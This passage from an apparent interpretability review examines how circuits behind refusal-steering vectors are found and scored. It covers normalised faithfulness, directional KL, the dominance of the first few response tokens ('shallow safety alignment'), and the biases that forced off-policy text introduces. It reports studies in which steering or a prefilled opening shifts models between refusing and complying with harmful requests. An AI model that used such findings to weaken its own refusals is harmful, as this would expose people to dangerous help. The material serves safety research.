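$m(C)$ is the score when only the circuit's edges carry steered values, $m(M)$ the score when all edges do, and $m(\varnothing)$ the score when none do. This is normalised restoration for a set of edges. The test changes activations directly instead of estimating the effect from gradients, so errors in the ranking can lead to a poor choice of edges but cannot inflate a circuit's score.

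The researchers call a circuit faithful if it reaches 85%. The totals below leave out edges before the steering layer, where the two runs are identical.

| Model | Total edges | Edges needed for 85% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

Other studies use similar thresholds. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) also requires 85%, including for Llama 3.2 3B. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 85% with 1–2% of a model's edges, though on one-word tasks. Cheng and colleagues describe their circuits, which contain a tenth of the edges, as highly localised. That is a small share, but 16,100 edges are too many to interpret one by one.

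An attention head's *queries* and *keys* determine which positions it reads from, and its *values* determine what it copies. In Gemma, 69% of all edges lead to queries or keys, but none of the 100 highest-ranked edges for the averaged steering vector do. Half of those 100 lead to MLPs, 34% to the final output and 16% to values. The vector seems to change what heads copy much more than which positions they read from. Gradients may understate the role of queries and keys, because attention weights close to 0 or 1 barely respond to small changes, so it is useful that Cheng and colleagues also tested this pattern during free generation.

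#### What 85% leaves open

A faithfulness of 85%, like any normalised restoration score, does not guarantee that the steered token is the most likely one. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) therefore also reports "hard" faithfulness, which records whether the circuit's most likely token matches the full model's. The paper describes this measure as closer to behaviour.

Small gaps are a problem here too, because the denominator can be very small when both models are nearly undecided between the two tokens. It cannot be negative, since the score is never positive without steering and never negative with full steering. *Query Circuits* (2025) found normalised faithfulness unstable on MMLU, which is not one of the simple tasks researchers usually use it for. Cheng and colleagues average faithfulness over positions. If they divide at each position before averaging, a near-tie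 between "the" and "some" has as much weight as a decisive choice between "Sure" and "I".

High faithfulness also does not mean that the circuit is a single mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed examples of two unrelated tasks, addition and tracking which object is in which box. On Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit from the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the mixed circuit had apparently combined two mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues pool prompts where steering causes a refusal with prompts where it prevents one, so their circuits could contain a separate mechanism for each.

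#### The complement and random circuits

The *complement* of a circuit contains all the edges outside it. Cheng and colleagues found that complements had close to zero faithfulness at every circuit size, and they take this as evidence that their circuits are complete. It is good evidence that the circuits contain something necessary. But the sizes include circuits too small to reach 85%, which must be missing edges that matter. If the complements of these small circuits also score near zero, a low score cannot show that a circuit is complete. The result could mean only that most of the steering has to pass through a few edges.

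Random circuits scored below 10%, even at twice the size of the smallest faithful circuit, so size alone does not make a circuit faithful. A more demanding comparison would choose the edges whose activations change most under steering, without using gradients. This would show how much the scoring method contributes.

### Testing on the responses used to find the circuit

Cheng and colleagues ranked the edges using the greedy responses they had kept from their test prompts, then measured faithfulness on the steered responses from the same set. They report no separate test prompts.

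Researchers usually evaluate a circuit on different examples from those they used to find it. Rai and colleagues describe this as the normal procedure, and *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* uses 500 examples to find circuits and another 500 to evaluate them. Without such a split, some edges may be included in the circuit only because they happened to help with these particular responses. The reported faithfulness is then somewhat too high, and the number of edges needed for 85% faithfulness is somewhat too low. Using the same logit difference to choose the edges and to evaluate them adds to the problem. *Beyond Patching* notes that ranking edges by KL divergence similarly optimises for the measure that researchers later use to evaluate the circuit.

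The bias may well be small, because the method scores each edge separately and averages over thousands of positions. A larger uncertainty is whether the same edges matter for other kinds of requests. Rai and colleagues compared circuits found on different versions of the same task, such as sentences with two or three people. Both circuits remained faithful on each other's version in only 43 of 136 pairs.

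The closest thing to a held-out test compares three steering vectors on Gemma and Llama: the averaged vector, one trained to make the desired responses more likely, and one trained to favour them over undesired responses. The vectors point in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlap by roughly 90% or more, measured as a share of the smaller circuit. When the researchers tested each vector's circuit on the responses produced with another vector, faithfulness remained high in every combination.

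Each vector produces its own responses, so the circuits cannot depend only on the exact wording of the responses used to find them. But all the responses answer the same pool of prompts, and all three vectors act at the same layer. The experiment supports the claim that different vectors use much the same route through the model. It does not show that this route is the same for new requests.

Even a held-out faithfulness score could favour the wrong circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method, on four tasks in pretrained language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. These figures are for faithfulness scored by KL divergence, but the study found similar reversals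 with logit differences. One cause is that replacing everything outside a circuit gives the remaining components unusual inputs. Cheng and colleagues take their replacements from the same text without steering, which is probably less disruptive than using activations from a different prompt, but the components still receive a mixture of steered and unsteered activations that occurs in neither run.

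### Directional KL divergence

The logit difference considers only two tokens, whereas steering changes the probabilities of all of them. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a score based on the KL divergence between whole distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Plain KL scores a patch by how far it moves the output away from the unsteered distribution. It ignores the steered distribution, so a patch can get a high score by making both behaviours less likely. *Directional KL divergence* subtracts the distance from the steered distribution:

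$$D = \mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{unsteered}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}}) - \mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{steered}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}}).$$

In the invented example below, the unsteered model opens with "I" 90% of the time and with "Sure" 5% of the time, and steering swaps these two figures. All other tokens share the remaining 5%. The last two columns show how much each patch changes the two scores.

| Patch | I | Sure | Other | Plain KL | Directional KL |
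|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: moves towards "Sure" | 45% | 50% | 5% | +0.51 | +2.55 |
| B: makes both openings less likely | 9% | 0.5% | 90.5% | +2.04 | 0 |
| C: replaces "I" with other tokens | 5% | 5% | 90% | +2.46 | +2.46 |

Plain KL gives Patch B four times the score of Patch A, though B makes "Sure" ten times less likely. Directional KL gives B no credit, but it scores Patch C almost as highly as A because C makes "I" less likely relative to "Sure", even though it doesn't make "Sure" more likely. The logit difference has the same weakness.

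Plain KL also fails with ordinary attribution patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) points out that the divergence is at its minimum of zero before any patch, so its gradient there is zero for every edge. EAP-IG avoids this by taking gradients at intermediate points.

For the directional score, Cheng and colleagues masked positions where the steered and unsteered distributions differed by less than a threshold, and tried thresholds of 0, 1 and 5. On Gemma and Llama, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those found with the logit difference. On Gemma, a threshold of 1 was marginally better and a threshold of 5 was marginally worse, possibly because it removed too many positions. The researchers kept the logit difference as their main score because it is better established.

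The agreement is less surprising once one expands the two divergences. Terms that do not depend on the patch drop out of the patch effect, and the normaliser cancels because both distributions add up to one. What remains is

$$\Delta D = \sum_v \bigl[P_{\text{steered}}(v) - P_{\text{unsteered}}(v)\bigr]\,\Delta z_v,$$

where $\Delta z_v$ is the patch's change to the logit of token $v$. Directional KL is thus a weighted logit difference over the whole vocabulary. If each model were certain of its first choice, it would equal the two-token score exactly. The similar results show that little depends on the choice of just two tokens, but both scores still compare steered and unsteered predictions after the same forced text.

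## How much the first few tokens decide

If most of a patch's effect comes from the first few tokens of the two responses, scoring the whole responses adds little to scoring those tokens alone. A researcher can check this without extra runs, because a response's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

### Splitting the effect by position

Write $\delta_g(t)$ for the change a patch makes to the log-probability of the foil's token at position $t$, and $\delta_f(t)$ for the same change in the fact. Adding up the differences over the first $k$ positions gives the cumulative effect:

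$$E(k) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \bigl[\delta_g(t) - \delta_f(t)\bigr].$$

A reply that has already ended contributes zero at later token positions. Until either reply ends, $E(k)$ is itself a patch effect, comparing a response that begins with the foil's first $k$ tokens to one that begins with the fact's first $k$ tokens. At the end of the longer reply, $E(k)$ equals the full effect $E$.

For the two patches in the worked example, the cumulative effects are:

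| Tokens counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | +6.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| Patch B | 0 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +3.0 |

Patch A's curve jumps at the first token and then stays flat, because the patch changes only how the reply begins. Patch B's curve starts at zero and climbs. A flat stretch means only that the patch has no further effect once the forced opening is in place. In free generation, the patch can still change the later text, because a different opening leads to a different reply.

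The shape of the curve can also reveal general damage. If the foil is the longer reply, a patch that makes every token slightly less likely makes the curve sink steadily past the end of the fact, whereas a patch that affects a choice between two continuations produces a step. Plotting the foil and the fact separately helps, as does looking at individual pairs as well as the average. If the step comes at position 3 in one pair and at position 12 in another, the average shows a gentle slope that neither pair has.

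### Why the opening matters so much for refusal

A compliant answer to a harmful request usually has a very unlikely first token and fairly predictable tokens after that. Since a log-probability cannot rise above zero, an unlikely token's log-probability can increase much more than a predictable one's. In the worked example, the foil's first token could gain up to 8 nats, while the other five could gain at most 2 nats in total.

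Refusals also tend to begin with one of a few phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

They then tested how much such an opening determines the rest of the reply. They prefilled a refusal opening in the pretrained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training, and let the models continue. GPT-4 judged whether the replies were harmful.

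| Prefilled opening | Llama-2-7B, harmful replies | Gemma-7B, harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

So a model doesn't need safety training to continue a refusal that someone else has started. The wording of the refusal matters too, presumably because an answer can still follow an apology but can hardly follow "but I cannot".

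Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured the same tendency token by token. They used 256 harmful instructions, each with a written refusal and a written harmful answer, and forced both texts on pretrained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In both models, the average probability of the next forced token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, for refusals and harmful answers alike.

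They also offer an explanation of why safety training changes the opening most. If the pretrained model already gives the next token of a refusal a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the matrix describing how the output probabilities respond to small changes in the logits has a squared norm below $2\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is small, training on that token can hardly change the model, so most of the learning happens at the few early tokens that the model does not yet predict.

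The explanation is plausible, but the proof depends on probabilities close to 1. Lyu and colleagues reasonably argue that a probability of around 0.5 is already high for ordinary prose. At 0.5, though, their bound on the squared norm is 1, which adds no information because the squared norm is always below 1. The measurements therefore support the general idea more than the theorem.

#### The divergence between chat and pretrained models

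The best-known evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response comes from Qi and colleagues, who compared chat models with their pretrained versions. They forced harmful answers on both versions and computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each position. For Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Qi and colleagues called this *shallow safety alignment*.

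They suggest that training never required models to learn to refuse beyond the first few tokens. People rarely write example refusals that start by helping and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations it could be penalised for.

This result is two years old and concerns two families of models, but Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They let Qwen3-0.6B respond to 500 harmful prompts, then forced each response on the same model with and without an instruction to refuse. The two sets of predictions differed most within the first 10 tokens, and the difference faded after about position 30. This set-up is closer to patching because both sets of predictions come from one model in two states, as they do with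 a donor run and a base run.

The divergence depended on the token as well as its position. Fu and colleagues compared the divergence at particular tokens with the average at the positions where those tokens occur. It was well above average at "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", but also at formatting marks such as asterisks and at the word "Title". An instruction to refuse makes a formatted document less likely, so these marks are probably early signs of compliance. But scoring on them could equally pick out components that only control layout.

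*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) found something similar when it counted the tokens that a pretrained model favoured more than its safety-trained version did. In harmful contexts there were 45 such tokens at the first three positions and 35 from position 15 onwards, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and other structural tokens, so a large divergence at a position does not show that the model is choosing between refusing and complying there.

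### Training that reaches further into the response

More recent work has looked for safety training whose effect lasts past the opening of a response. In this literature, "deep" can mean either further into the response or deeper inside the network. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) use the second meaning in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They used three methods to train Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse: imitating example responses, imitating examples that include reasoning about safety, and learning from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

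Training on reasoning gave the most distinctive results. In Llama and Qwen, it made the difference between harmful and harmless prompts grow gradually from layer to layer, whereas the other two methods produced a peak in the middle layers. No method achieved all three properties the researchers wanted: refusal that does not depend on a few components, safety without a loss of capability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. A refusal computed across many layers can still take effect entirely at the first token, so these results do not show how far into the response the training has an effect.

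Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured effects along the response with a quantity very close to $\delta_g(t)$. They forced 200 unsafe responses on a model before and after safety training and recorded how much the training lowered each token's log-probability, up to position 128. They compared a standard method of training on pairs of responses with a version that presents the pairs in stages, from easy to hard.

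Across three models, the standard method lowered the log-probability of tokens between positions 20 and 100 by an average of 3.3 per token, and the staged method lowered it by 9.0. The total reduction over all positions was about three times as large with the staged method. The staged models were also less likely to continue a harmful answer that the researchers had started for them, so the difference mattered for behaviour.

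With the standard method, a drop of 3.3 nats per token over 81 positions adds up to about 270 nats, far more than the first token is likely to contribute. The first few tokens can therefore decide what a model writes and still account for a small part of the summed score. Whether they dominate the sum depends on how long the responses are and how much the intervention changes each later token.

Some of that drop may have little to do with harm. The training method rewards a lower likelihood for the rejected responses, and a model can achieve this partly by making their general style less likely. The fairest check is to measure ordinary text too. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to be safe, reports a high and sustained KL divergence from the original model on safety data and a very low one on general data. This is better evidence that the change is specific to safety, though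 KL divergence alone does not show whether the later changes help the model refuse.

Models also appear to retain information about harm after their outputs have stopped reflecting it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and examines the model's activations there. Harmful and harmless responses are much easier to tell apart at these tokens than at the last ordinary token, and they become easier to distinguish as the response gets longer. A component that carries this information might have almost no effect on the forced words around it, so the curve could be flat after the opening even if the model still has the information.

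### How concentrated the steering effect is

Cheng and colleagues trained steering vectors on example responses that were 512 tokens long. They report, without giving figures, that training worked significantly better with only the first 64 tokens. They explain that refusal typically shows early in a response, so the early tokens are the most important ones to train on. This fits the other evidence, although 64 tokens is several sentences, much more than an opening such as "I cannot".

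The second piece of evidence is a count of positions where steering changed the predictions of Gemma 2 2B.

| Positions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 153,896 | 100% |
| Steered and unsteered top tokens differ | 40,473 | 26% |
| KL divergence of at least 1 | 31,100 | 20% |
| KL divergence of at least 5 | 2,423 | 1.6% |

These positions come from 358 responses, so a typical response has about 430 positions. Only about seven of those have a divergence of 5 or more, so the effect is concentrated in a few positions. But the counts don't show where those positions are. They could be the first seven tokens, or the beginnings of paragraphs and list items throughout the response. A plot of divergence against position would show which.

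Even if all seven were at the start, some of the concentration could come from how Cheng and colleagues chose the averaged vector. They selected it partly for its effect on the probabilities of typical refusal openings, which favours vectors that act strongly on the first token.

#### Long responses outweigh short ones

If Cheng and colleagues pool the positions of all responses before averaging, as their description suggests, a response with more positions influences the ranking more. For Llama 3.2 3B, the 83 unsteered refusals of harmful prompts supplied 592 positions, while the 83 steered, compliant responses to the same prompts supplied 7,029. The compliant responses would then count about twelve times as much.

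These numbers most likely count only the positions left after masking, although the paper labels them as the total number of response tokens. The matching numbers for Gemma add up to 38,773, which is close to the 40,473 positions where the top tokens differ and far below 153,896. If so, a Llama refusal supplies about 7 comparisons and a compliant response about 85.

The imbalance can change which edges rank highest. In this invented example, edge 1 has an effect of 2.0 at each of 7 positions in a refusal and 0.1 at each of 85 positions in a compliant response. Edge 2 has no effect in the refusal and an effect of 0.4 at every position in the compliant response.

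| Average | Edge 1 | Edge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Over all 92 positions | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Within each response, then over the two responses | 1.05 | 0.20 |

Pooling the tokens from both responses ranks edge 2 first, although edge 1 is much stronger in the refusal. Averaging within each response first gives the two responses equal weight, but it doesn't give their opening tokens extra weight. A decisive first token still gets only 1/85 of the weight in the compliant response's average.

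### Ways to handle the opening

The simplest option is to score only the opening. This is suitable for studying which behaviour the model starts, and it removes a lot of noise. If a patch causes independent random changes with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats at each token, the total noise over 300 tokens has a standard deviation of about 3.5 nats, which could easily hide a real effect at the first token. However, the researcher has to decide where the opening ends. The cumulative curve can help if the researcher chooses the cut-off using different pairs from those used to rank the components.

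A score that leaves out the opening tokens instead measures whether a component keeps a behaviour going after it has started. This seems less useful as a main score for refusal. A pretrained model can already continue a refusal, so the components that score highly may be ones that keep any text consistent, and those that start the refusal may score zero.

A compromise is to keep every position but give the early ones more weight:

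$$E_w = \sum_t w_t\,\bigl[\delta_g(t) - \delta_f(t)\bigr].$$

If the first token has a weight of 1 and each later token has half the weight of the one before, Patch A still scores +6.0 and Patch B drops from +3.0 to about +0.8. Fu and colleagues argue similarly that a training loss which treats all positions alike dilutes the safety signal. But a weighted sum is not the log of a ratio between two probabilities. The right weights can also produce almost any ranking, so a researcher should fix the weights in advance.

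The weights could also depend on how much the unpatched base and donor runs differ at each position. Masking is a simple version of this, with weights of 0 and 1. Weighting by difference finds important positions wherever they are, but it also gives weight to asterisks and titles if the two runs differ there.

Varying the opening words does not reduce their influence, but it keeps one token from being treated as the whole behaviour. A researcher can force the same compliant answer after "Sure", after "Here" and with no introduction, then rank the attention heads for each version. A head that ranks highly only with "Sure" probably has more to do with that word than with compliance. Refusal openings need to be varied too, because "I apologize" and "I apologize, but I cannot" led to quite different rates of harmful replies in Qi and colleagues' test.

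Finally, the fact and the foil can share an opening. With "I will not explain" and "I will explain", the curve stays at zero until the third token. The curve may still have one large step, but at the choice between "not" and "explain", which is much closer to the behaviour than the choice between "Sorry" and "Sure". However, this score does not measure any change in the likelihood of the shared opening.

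For refusal, it seems sensible to report the opening score and a shared-opening score along with the full sum. A component that ranks highly on the first two probably affects the decision to refuse. If a component ranks highly only on the full sum, its curve needs a closer look.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the decision to refuse may come hundreds of tokens into the response. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by running Qwen 3 8B with its reasoning mode off. Fu and colleagues count positions from the start of the response, so in any response that begins with reasoning, their early peak falls in the reasoning.

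Keeping one reasoning text fixed and forcing the two answers after it can miss a patch's effect completely. Suppose a patch raises the share of reasoning texts that end in a decision to comply from 5% to 60%, but the answer always matches the decision in the reasoning text. With the reasoning text fixed, the patch has no effect on the answers.

To include the reasoning, one has to add up over all the reasoning texts $r$ that the model might write:

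$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r).$$

Estimating this probability takes more than one forced run. A researcher can sample reasoning texts with and without the patch, force both answers after each sample, and average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. For long answers, a few samples will dominate the average, so the estimate may need a great many samples. It is easier to score only the opening of the answer, or to force complete responses that include their own reasoning. Forcing complete responses brings back the problem of length, because most of their tokens belong to the reasoning.

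The closest evidence on where in a response a model decides comes from *ShallowDefend* (2026), which trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation, then a token that states its decision. The divergence between the safety-trained version and an otherwise similar version without safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision token, and then gradually disappears. A score that covered only the first few tokens of the response would miss most of this divergence.

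Both versions also differ sharply from the original model at the first token. The original starts answering immediately, while the other two start with an assessment, so this difference reflects the format rather than the decision. For a model that reasons first, it makes more sense to measure positions from the decision than from the start of the response.

### Sycophancy and style

Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal and warn that some of their findings may not apply to other behaviours. The curves for flattery and verse would probably differ from those for refusal.

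Flattery could appear early or late in a response. When a user objects to a correct answer, a model that gives in may start with "You're right", and the curve should rise immediately. When a user asks for a critique of their haiku, both an honest critic and a flatterer might start by praising an image. The two responses would then diverge only when one of them turns to the poem's faults, perhaps 30 tokens later, and a score based on the first token would miss almost all of the difference.

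For verse, the first clear difference could be the line break at the end of the first line. A patch could also affect each later choice of line length and rhyme, so the curve might rise in small steps throughout the poem. But once a poem has a few lines, the model may continue it as readily as it continues a refusal, and the curve would then rise little from there.

These are predictions, but Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' 50 pairs for each behaviour would be enough to test them.

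## What goes wrong when the model is scored on text it would not write

A forced foil is usually *off-policy text*, meaning text the model would be unlikely to write after the prompt under study. The fact is usually *on-policy*, because the model wrote it. Treating the two texts alike can distort the patch effect. Some distortions follow from the arithmetic of the score, so they can affect any study that uses it. Their size in practice is much less certain, because most experiments on off-policy text measured something other than a patch effect.

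### The model did not choose the foil's opening

The score conditions each token on the foil's earlier tokens, so the likelihoods of later tokens measure how readily the model continues a compliant answer, not whether it would start one.

Suppose a model begins to comply in one response in 3,000. It continues complying in 60% of those and switches to refusing in the rest, so it fully complies in one response in 5,000. A patch doesn't change how often the model begins to comply, but it stops the switch to refusing and raises the log-likelihood of each of 300 later tokens in the scored foil by 0.02 nats. If the fact's likelihood stays the same, the patch effect is +6.0, and the foil is about 400 times as likely as before. But the overall rate of full compliance has risen only from one response in 5,000 to one in 3,000.

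Write $O$ for all compliant openings. Then

$$P(\text{comply}) = P(O)\,P(\text{comply} \mid O),$$

if one ignores replies that start as refusals and end as answers. A patch that acts only on later tokens can never raise the left side above $P(O)$. (If the worry is that a user will prefill the opening, the second factor is the one that matters, and the later tokens measure the right thing.)

A surprising opening also changes how the model predicts the words after it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied this with *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. It is near zero when the model is almost sure of the next token. They gave Llama-3.1-70B a fixed context, appended one token that the model had ranked high or low, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. The results roughly fitted a line:

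$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy before the appended token, $\Delta H$ is the change in entropy, and $S$ is the token's surprise, or negative log-probability. The slope $a$ was similar for chat prompts, web text, and the pretrained version of the model, but the intercept $\beta$ was strongly negative only with chat formatting. So in a chat, the model usually becomes more certain as it goes along, and a surprising token works against this. Steering activations towards the pattern for high surprise raised entropy, so the pattern is at least partly a cause of the increase.

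A component could score highly even if it has no role in refusing. If patching it weakened the surprise signal after a forced "Sure", the model would be more certain about its next words, and the predictable words in the foil would become more likely. G. and Lindsey did not patch components to compare two responses, so we can't tell from their work how much of a real patch's effect comes from this.

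One control is to force only the foil's opening and let the unpatched model write several continuations, so that the rest of each response is text the model would write in that position. A researcher keeps the continuations that comply and scores them with and without the patch. If the patch raises the likelihood of the later tokens in the original foil but not in the new continuations, its effect is probably specific to that foil's wording.

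### One text stands for a whole class

The probability that a model refuses is a sum over every refusal it might write:

$$P(R) = \sum_{r \in R} P(r \mid x).$$

Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.9, split equally among 1,000 wordings. Each wording has a probability of 0.0009 and a log-probability of about −7.0. A patch narrows the refusals to ten wordings, which still share 0.9, so each now has a log-probability of about −2.4. The model refuses as often as before. But if the scored refusal is among the ten, it gains 4.6 nats, and the patch appears to strengthen refusal a hundredfold. If it is not among the ten, its likelihood falls sharply, and the same patch appears to strongly promote compliance.

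Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described this problem for multiple-choice questions. Different wordings of one answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a limited amount of probability, so a correct option can lose to a wrong one because the model has spread its probability over synonyms. Their remedy reweights each option by how likely it is in the context of the task before the model has seen the particular question:

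$$\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_0),$$

where $x_0$ is a neutral prompt for the task.

This correction alone does not change the measured patch effect, because the second term is the same with and without the patch and cancels when the researcher subtracts the base margin. It helps only if the researcher also patches the run on the neutral prompt. The corrected score then excludes the patch's effects on the text that don't depend on the request. This helps control for general changes in wording, but it does not sum over the missing refusals.

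*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the competition cannot change which option wins if all strings outside the listed options together hold less probability than the gap between the top two options. This condition is easy to check for one-word answers, but it almost never holds for written-out responses. In the example above, the scored refusal has a probability of 0.0009 before the patch, so nearly all the probability is on other texts.

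#### Scoring several refusals

The obvious remedy is to score several refusals by the logarithm of their summed probabilities (*log-sum-exp*), as $S_{\text{any}}$ does for foils. If the list includes 50 of the 1,000 wordings, their total probability is 0.045 and its logarithm is about −3.1.

But a short list can fail in the same way as a single text. If the ten surviving wordings are a random selection, there is a 60% chance that none of them is on the list, in which case the list's total probability falls sharply. The list has to contain most of the probability both before and after the patch, which may be possible for short refusals but not for answers of several hundred tokens.

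Sampling avoids the need for a complete list. The researcher lets the unpatched model write $K$ refusals $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and averages how many times more or less likely the patch makes each one:

$$\log \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(R)}{P_{\text{base}}(R)} \approx \log \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\Delta S(r_k)}.$$

In the example, one refusal in 100 becomes 100 times as likely and the others become practically impossible. The average ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, which is the right answer. Averaging the changes in log-likelihood instead would give a badly wrong answer, because the log-likelihoods of the other refusals can fall by any amount.

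The estimate still needs enough samples. A sample of fifty refusals would miss all ten surviving wordings about 60% of the time. Sampling refusals from the patched model as well, and estimating the same change backwards, can reveal the problem. Here the backward estimate would be about +4.6, far from the correct value of 0. When the two estimates disagree this much, the patch has changed how the model refuses, and the likelihoods do not reliably show whether it refuses.

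### The fact is the more natural text

In most studies the fact is the model's own greedy output, so every token in it was the model's most likely next token, which is not generally true of the foil. A patch can therefore move the margin towards the foil by making the model less confident in all its predictions.

If the model has two possible openings, with probabilities of 0.99 for the fact and 0.01 for the foil, the margin is −4.6. A patch that halves every logit moves the margin to −2.3, which gives a patch effect of +2.3. Yet the patch carries no information about refusing, and the model still picks the fact 91% of the time.

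If a patch multiplies all logits at one position by $\beta$, the log-probability of token $v$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d \log p_v}{d\beta} = z_v - \sum_u p_u z_u.$$

The right side compares the token's logit with the probability-weighted average logit. Lowering $\beta$ flattens the distribution, which raises the probability of every token whose logit is below that average and lowers the probability of every token above it. The fact is made of greedy tokens, which have the highest logit at each step, so flattening lowers the probability of each one. It also raises the probability of the foil's unlikely opening.

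However, the foil's predictable later words lose probability, so the total depends on the foil's length. Suppose the fact has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. Every foil token after the first also has a probability of 0.99, and each position has only one rival token. Halving the logits then favours the foil if it has at most 36 tokens. If the foil is longer, the same patch looks like a cause of refusal.

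#### Why the model's own text loses under any patch

A similar bias arises even when a patch does not flatten anything. Suppose the researcher samples the fact from the base run instead of decoding greedily. The average amount of log-likelihood that the fact loses under a patch is then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[S_{\text{base}}(f) - S_{\text{patched}}(f)\bigr] = \mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{base}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}}) \ge 0.$$

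Any patch that changes the distribution of responses therefore makes the fact less likely on average, regardless of how it affects refusal.

The same reasoning applies to the full gap between the donor and base margins. If the fact is a sample from the base run and the foil is a sample from the donor run, the expected gap is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{base}} \,\|\, P_{\text{donor}}) + \mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{donor}} \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}).$$

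The gap is positive even if both runs always refuse and differ only in style. A large gap shows that the two runs produce different texts, but someone still has to read them to see whether the behaviour differs. These formulas don't hold exactly for greedy responses, but the selection works in much the same way.

#### How much less certain models are on other text

The best measurements come from G. and Lindsey, who had five chat models from different developers answer the same 20 prompts. Each model then processed all five models' answers as forced text in the assistant's turn. Every model had lower average entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The pretrained version of Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no such difference, so the effect seems to come from the training that turns a pretrained model into a chat model.

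These are the same next-token predictions that a patching score uses, so this is the most relevant evidence on unequal naturalness, although it doesn't measure patch effects. The gap also depends strongly on the model, from 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token at about 70 billion parameters to roughly zero at about 2 billion. If the surprise of the forced words differs by as much as the entropy, the larger models would predict another model's 300-token answer 30 to 120 nats worse than one of their own. Subtracting the unpatched margin removes this difference from the patch effect, but the foil's likelihood still has much more room to rise than the fact's.

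Having the model write the foil itself only partly solves the problem. G. and Lindsey took the first few words of the model's answer to "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting" and placed them after a prompt that asked the model to think of any food. In all eight topics they tested, the chat model wrote the rest of its answer with higher entropy than when the same words followed the original prompt. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the section's heading, figure and later discussion all support this one.) The pretrained model showed the reverse.

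They explain this by showing that the chat model largely settles on a topic before it starts to answer. Like the words about haggis, a foil that the model wrote under an instruction to refuse, or after a request about a bomb, is the model's own text but no longer fits the prompt.

#### Random patches and irrelevant foils

A random patch of the same size shows how far the margin moves when the intervention has no relevant content. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares its steering vectors with random vectors of equal length, and fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before scoring any test answers. Studies that switch off whole heads can switch off random heads as a control. *Matching Object or Relation?* found that switching off the three top-ranked heads reduced accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, more than switching off three random ones.

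A random control can disturb the model less than the patch being tested, even when the two changes are the same size. A random vector may point mostly in directions that have little effect on later layers, and a random head may have contributed little to begin with. A stricter control takes the activation from a real but unrelated prompt and rescales the change to the same length.

An irrelevant foil tests the other side of the comparison. After the question about opening a locked car, the researcher could also force a pancake recipe. In this invented example, both patches have an ordinary effect of +4:

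| Patch | Refusal | Car instructions | Pancake recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model less decided | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| Favours compliance | −1 | +3 | 0 |

Comparing against the recipe shows that only one of them has anything to do with the request. Flattening the output distribution raises the probability of unlikely tokens the most, so before the patch, the irrelevant text should be about as improbable as the real foil, and in the same places. A recipe with a very surprising first word is a poor match for a foil with a mildly surprising one.

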